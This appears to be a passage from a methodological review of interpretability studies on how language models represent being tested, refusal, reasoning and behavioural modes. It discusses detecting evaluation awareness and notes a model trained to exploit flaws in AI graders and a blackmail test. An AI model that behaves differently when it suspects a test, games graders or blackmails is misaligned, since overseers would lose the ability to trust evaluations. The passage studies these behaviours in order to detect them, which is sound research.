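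The residual stream of Gemma 3 1B has 1,152 dimensions, so a plane can separate any split of 1,153 prompts into two groups, including a random one. With 2,306 prompts, a plane can separate half of all possible splits. A difference in means is less flexible than a fitted plane, but it can also separate random groups. If activations were independent noise of equal size in all 1,152 dimensions, the difference in means between two random groups of 100 prompts would separate those prompts with an AUROC above 0.999. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces this effect.

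Testing on held-out prompts reveals this kind of separation, but not a difference in wording that runs through the whole dataset. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a dataset of 400 prompts that researchers use to measure suspicion of being tested. A classifier trained only on word counts from part of the dataset separated the remaining prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The best probe that Nayan and colleagues found in 35 models reached 0.86 on the same dataset.

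Noël also made meaningless directions by randomly choosing which prompt in each training pair to label as the evaluation. The usual score is the distance between 0.5 and the AUROC at the best layer. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the scores an earlier study had published for four models.

The direction depends heavily on phrasing. Noël put the same tasks into 36 pairs of framings, one for evaluation and one for deployment, and computed a direction from each pair in ten instruction-tuned models. Directions from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different framings had a cosine of 0.37. In four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the framings. A researcher who used a single pair could have concluded either that test awareness rises with model size or that it falls. Noël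 presents this as a flaw in the measurement and leaves open whether the models represent being tested.

### Control without prediction

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built such a direction from 16 matched pairs of prompts and tested separation, prediction and control. In all six of their models, the direction separated benchmark prompts from real user messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. They sampled three answers to each of 1,000 benchmark prompts and had GPT-5.4 score from 0 to 3 how clearly each answer showed awareness of being tested. The rank correlation between projection onto the direction and score stayed below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, the peak correlation was lower than for random directions.

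This failure is partly due to how rarely the models mentioned a test. If a behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of answers, even a perfect predictor has a rank correlation of at most about $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. Olmo3-32B had a score above zero on 6.1% of answers, which gives a ceiling of 0.41. For Nemotron3-49B the share was 0.17%, so even a perfect direction could have reached a correlation of only about 0.07. AUROC would have been a better measure because it has no such ceiling.

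Steering nevertheless worked in three of the four models where Heidari and colleagues tried it. The largest increase in the average score was about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The longest steering vectors were as long as an average activation, and some settings made the fourth model, Qwen3-32B, return empty answers. They therefore have evidence that the direction can make a model mention tests, but little evidence that it explains which answers mention tests without steering.

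### State or scale

Suppose a researcher rates requests from 0 (harmless) to 10 (clearly harmful) and measures their projection on a refusal direction. These invented values show what a scale and a state would predict:

| Rating | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection if there is a scale | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Projection if there is a state | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 9.4 | 9.5 |

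Most studies use only prompts from the two ends of the range. These would produce two widely separated clusters whether the model has distinct regimes or varies along a continuous scale. If it varies along a scale, the gap would exist only because nobody had written prompts for the middle. Clusters are evidence for a distinct regime only if the prompts cover the range evenly.

The average at each rating can also rise smoothly when every prompt is at one end or the other, if each request switches the model at a slightly different rating. The researcher should therefore look at the individual projections at a rating of 5, which should form two groups if the model switches between states and one group in the middle if it moves along a scale. But a single peak doesn't rule out separate states, because two equally large normal distributions with the same spread merge into one peak unless their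 means are more than two standard deviations apart.

Raw projections suit this test better than SAE activations, because a JumpReLU threshold can make a gradual drift look like a switch.

A graded test also needs a control. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) puts the numbers 4 to 20 into eight sentences and looks for unusually large distances between activations at 10, where numbers gain a digit. It uses 15 as the control, because equally large distances there would mean that the spacing is simply uneven. *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (2026) blends the input vectors of two words in varying proportions and records the relative probability of two opposite answers, such as "bright" and "dark". Repeating this on networks with random weights shows how much of any jump in that probability comes from the architecture.

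An abrupt change in behaviour is weaker evidence of a distinct regime than an abrupt change in activations. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), changing "drastically" to "dramatically" in an instruction could switch a model from acting to abstaining. But a model that always picks the more likely of two options will make this switch when the probability of abstaining rises from 49% to 51%, so a small change on a smooth internal scale could produce the same jump.

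In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tested for states by studying how layers transform nearby activations. They rotated an activation in small steps without changing its length, passed each version through several layers, and measured how fast the output moved. Where the output moves slowly, the layers draw neighbouring activations together, and the region is called a basin. A stretch between two basins where the output moves quickly acts as a barrier.

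In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found two basins along the refusal direction at many tokens, one for tokens of a compliant answer and one for tokens of a refusal. When they moved only the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the later tokens tended to lie in that basin too.

This is more direct evidence for discreteness than a pair of clusters, but it comes from a few illustrative requests. Barriers also separate activations taken from random places in ordinary text, so a barrier alone doesn't identify a regime. A simpler explanation for the persistence is that a model usually continues a refusal once it has written the opening.

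In a larger test on language, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese on 10,000 tokens of web text. For each token, they chose the steering strength that placed it at the bottom of the next basin. The model produced a non-Chinese token in 6.6% of cases, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. The position of the basins therefore helps predict how much steering a token needs, at least for languages with different scripts.

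### What the end of the prompt cannot explain

The model computes its activations at the last prompt token before it samples any of the answer. If a researcher samples ten answers to one prompt and the model refuses in four, all ten have the same activations at that token. Those activations may help predict the 40% refusal rate, but they cannot explain why the model refused in one answer and complied in another.

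If $r$ is a prompt's rate of the behaviour and $Y$ is 1 for an answer that shows it and 0 otherwise, then the variance across all answers splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathbb{E}[r(1-r)]$$

Activations at the end of the prompt can explain only the $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ part of the variance in answers. Suppose half the prompts have a rate of 0.2 and half have a rate of 0.6. The total variance is then 0.24, and $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is 0.04, or 17% of it. Even a projection that gave every prompt's rate exactly would classify individual answers with an AUROC of only 0.71. Among answers to the same prompt, its AUROC would be 0.5.

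*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) keeps its claim within this limit. It uses last-token activations to predict how often a fine-tuned model shows an unwanted behaviour under each of several system prompts, and it measures activations and behaviour on separate questions. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) compares methods for predicting behaviour in individual answers. It samples four answers from each prompt, so a score based on the prompt alone must be the same for all four.

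Explaining a particular answer requires activations from that answer, but these introduce a new confound. Once the model has written "I'm sorry", a direction that detects those words will predict refusal perfectly. The most useful tokens come after two answers to the same prompt have begun to differ but before either shows the behaviour. Later activations don't always help. Heidari and colleagues also measured activations at the last token of each answer, and the correlation with the awareness score was still no better than for random directions.

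### When no feature separates the conditions

If a model behaves differently on two sets of prompts, its activations must differ somewhere, because it computes its output from them. So if a search finds no feature that separates the two sets, this shows only that the SAE has no single feature that does so at the layer and position searched. The difference may lie in the SAE's reconstruction error, or feature splitting may have divided it among several weak features.

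A difference between conditions may be spread over many features that are individually too weak to detect. Suppose 100 independent features each differ with a Cohen's d of 0.2, and there are 100 prompts in each condition. A typical feature has a p-value of about 0.16, so probably none will survive correction for testing the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder. But the sum of all 100 has a Cohen's d of 2 and separates the conditions with an AUROC of 0.92.

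The post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* found that two SAE features could replace the refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini, a model trained on instruction-like data. In Gemma models, however, no small set of features reproduced the effect of steering with a sycophancy direction. Someone who searched only the Gemma features might have concluded that the models had no such direction.

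The SAE may lack a feature for the regime. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that grade AI answers. An SAE trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting graders. The paper's tool, which describes activations in words, detected that idea at the same layer, just before the middle of the network. Two-thirds of the way through the network, it detected only the individual habits.

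A null result is more informative if the researcher also trains a probe on the raw activations. If the probe separates held-out prompts but no SAE feature does, the SAE is probably the problem. If the probe fails too, the researcher can check the method on a known difference of similar size, then try other layers and tokens.

### Behavioural mode axes

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,200 scenarios for *Your LLM, Your Style*, each offering two sensible ways to act, which they call behavioural modes. In one scenario, six bags of groceries are in the kitchen, and the model can either sort them or take things out as needed. The scenarios cover 20 patterns of behaviour, such as organisation and financial risk. For each pattern, they paired texts that give reasons for opposite options in the same scenario. The behavioural mode axis is the difference between the average activations for the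 two sets of texts.

Strong evidence shows that steering controls the models' choices. On new scenarios, seven instruction-tuned models chose the target option an average of 21.3% of the time without steering, 82.7% when steered in one direction, and 9.6% when steered in the other. Liu and colleagues built the axes from scenarios about what the model itself would do, but the same axes worked when the model gave advice or carried out a task. The gap between the two extremes was 79.6 percentage points in the original kind of scenario and 67.4 in tasks.

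None of the paper's three research questions covers whether a model's unsteered projection predicts its choice. The results also don't show whether the model's states are discrete, because a forced choice between two options has only two outcomes, whether the activations behind it switch or vary smoothly. Liu and colleagues define a mode as a concrete way of acting, which doesn't require a discrete state, but a reader could easily take the word to mean one.

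They also built axes from the models' final answers instead of the reasons. The average cosine between the two kinds of axis was only 0.37. In the grocery scenario, both axes made the model leave the bags unsorted, but with the axis from reasons it said it liked the flexibility, while with the axis from answers it said it couldn't be bothered. Liu and colleagues then trained an SAE and looked for features aligned with each axis. They found one for improvisation and one for indifference, which fits the model's two explanations.

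The sample texts for the improvisation feature include an "improv session" and "improv storytelling", so the feature may partly track the word "improv" or a kind of performance. The feature's alignment with the axis also doesn't show that it is active when a model responds flexibly.

### A reasoning mode

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) asked whether reasoning is an internal state that can be triggered without asking the model to reason. The researchers gave six chat models the same arithmetic word problems, both with an instruction to answer directly and with one to work step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). They compared SAE features as each model began its answer, and tested the features with the largest mean differences by steering.

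Strengthening one feature at the first step of the answer raised the share of problems Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved from 24.5%, when told to answer directly, to 73.3%. Chain-of-thought prompting reached 79.3%, but its answers averaged 234 tokens, compared with 83 for steering. Steering with the difference in means worked nearly as well in this model (68.4%) but much worse in Gemma 3 4B, where it reached 16.2%, compared with 74.0% for the SAE feature.

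The evidence on generalisation is mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the feature also responded to "Think" and "Solve carefully". When the instruction asked for words such as "First" and "Therefore" but no calculation, the feature was less active than under direct prompting, which is evidence against it simply detecting cue words. But the top 25 candidate features from different datasets overlapped little. The arithmetic set shared about five with a set of science questions and four with a logic task. Features from the arithmetic and science sets still improved results on both arithmetic and logic.

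He et al. also suppressed the top 25 features in Qwen3-4B during chain-of-thought prompting. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on arithmetic and from 98.8% to 62.8% on logic. Their table doesn't include a comparison with suppressing 25 other active features, so some of the drop might reflect general damage to the model. A length limit may also have contributed to the arithmetic result. On the science questions, the model's chain-of-thought answers averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of 12, which suggests a cut-off near 512. Suppression lengthened the arithmetic answers from 421 to 479 tokens, so if the same limit applied, more of them may have been cut off before the final number. The logic answers became shorter, so the logic result is better evidence of the features' effect.

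In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, suppressing the most active features in a reasoning model consistently disrupted mathematical notation and the box around the final answer. A grader that checks for the box could therefore count a formatting error as a failure of reasoning.

The feature's activity peaks early in the answer and quickly fades. He et al. take it as a trigger for a reasoning mode, but it could instead select a way of opening the answer, after which the model continues from its own text. Inserting tokens, as Ma et al. did with their candidates, would test how far wording alone activates the feature. To test prediction, a researcher could check whether the feature is more active on the direct prompts where the model sometimes writes out its working anyway. To test for discreteness, the researcher could gradually raise the steering strength and see whether the activations later in the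 answer form two groups.

### Suspicion of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders instead of SAE features to detect Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and the trained autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

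For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated a description of the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description referred to an evaluation, and one that did was enough to flag the transcript. Because these activations come from the responses, the method can distinguish two answers to the same prompt.

No one can observe directly whether the model suspects a test, so they checked whether the measure moved as expected under three changes:

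- They compared evaluations with real use. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. In real coding sessions the rate was 2 in 50, and both sessions were about designing evaluations.
- They steered the model towards or away from a direction for being tested. The measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they sampled.
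- They rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on each, though several of the differences were within noise.

The steering check shows that the tool can detect this direction when a researcher adds it, but it is weaker evidence about what the model represents unaided, because the direction came from prompts that stated the model was being tested. The rewritten prompts are more informative because they keep the task and change the setting. However, they also change the format, and the judge counted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. A model may recognise a benchmark's layout without suspecting that it is being tested.

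The percentages are also hard to interpret because a single description that mentions an evaluation is enough to flag a transcript. If 0.1% of descriptions mentioned an evaluation by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged. At an error rate of 1%, about 39% would be. The descriptions do contain false claims, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they were repeated across several tokens, which the rule does not require.

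The measure can also miss suspicion stated openly in the model's output. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model's responses stated that it was being tested, apparently because 50 tokens from a long response often did not include the relevant passage. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. The paper recommends the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions, and does not take a rate of 20% to mean that the model is 20% confident it is being tested.
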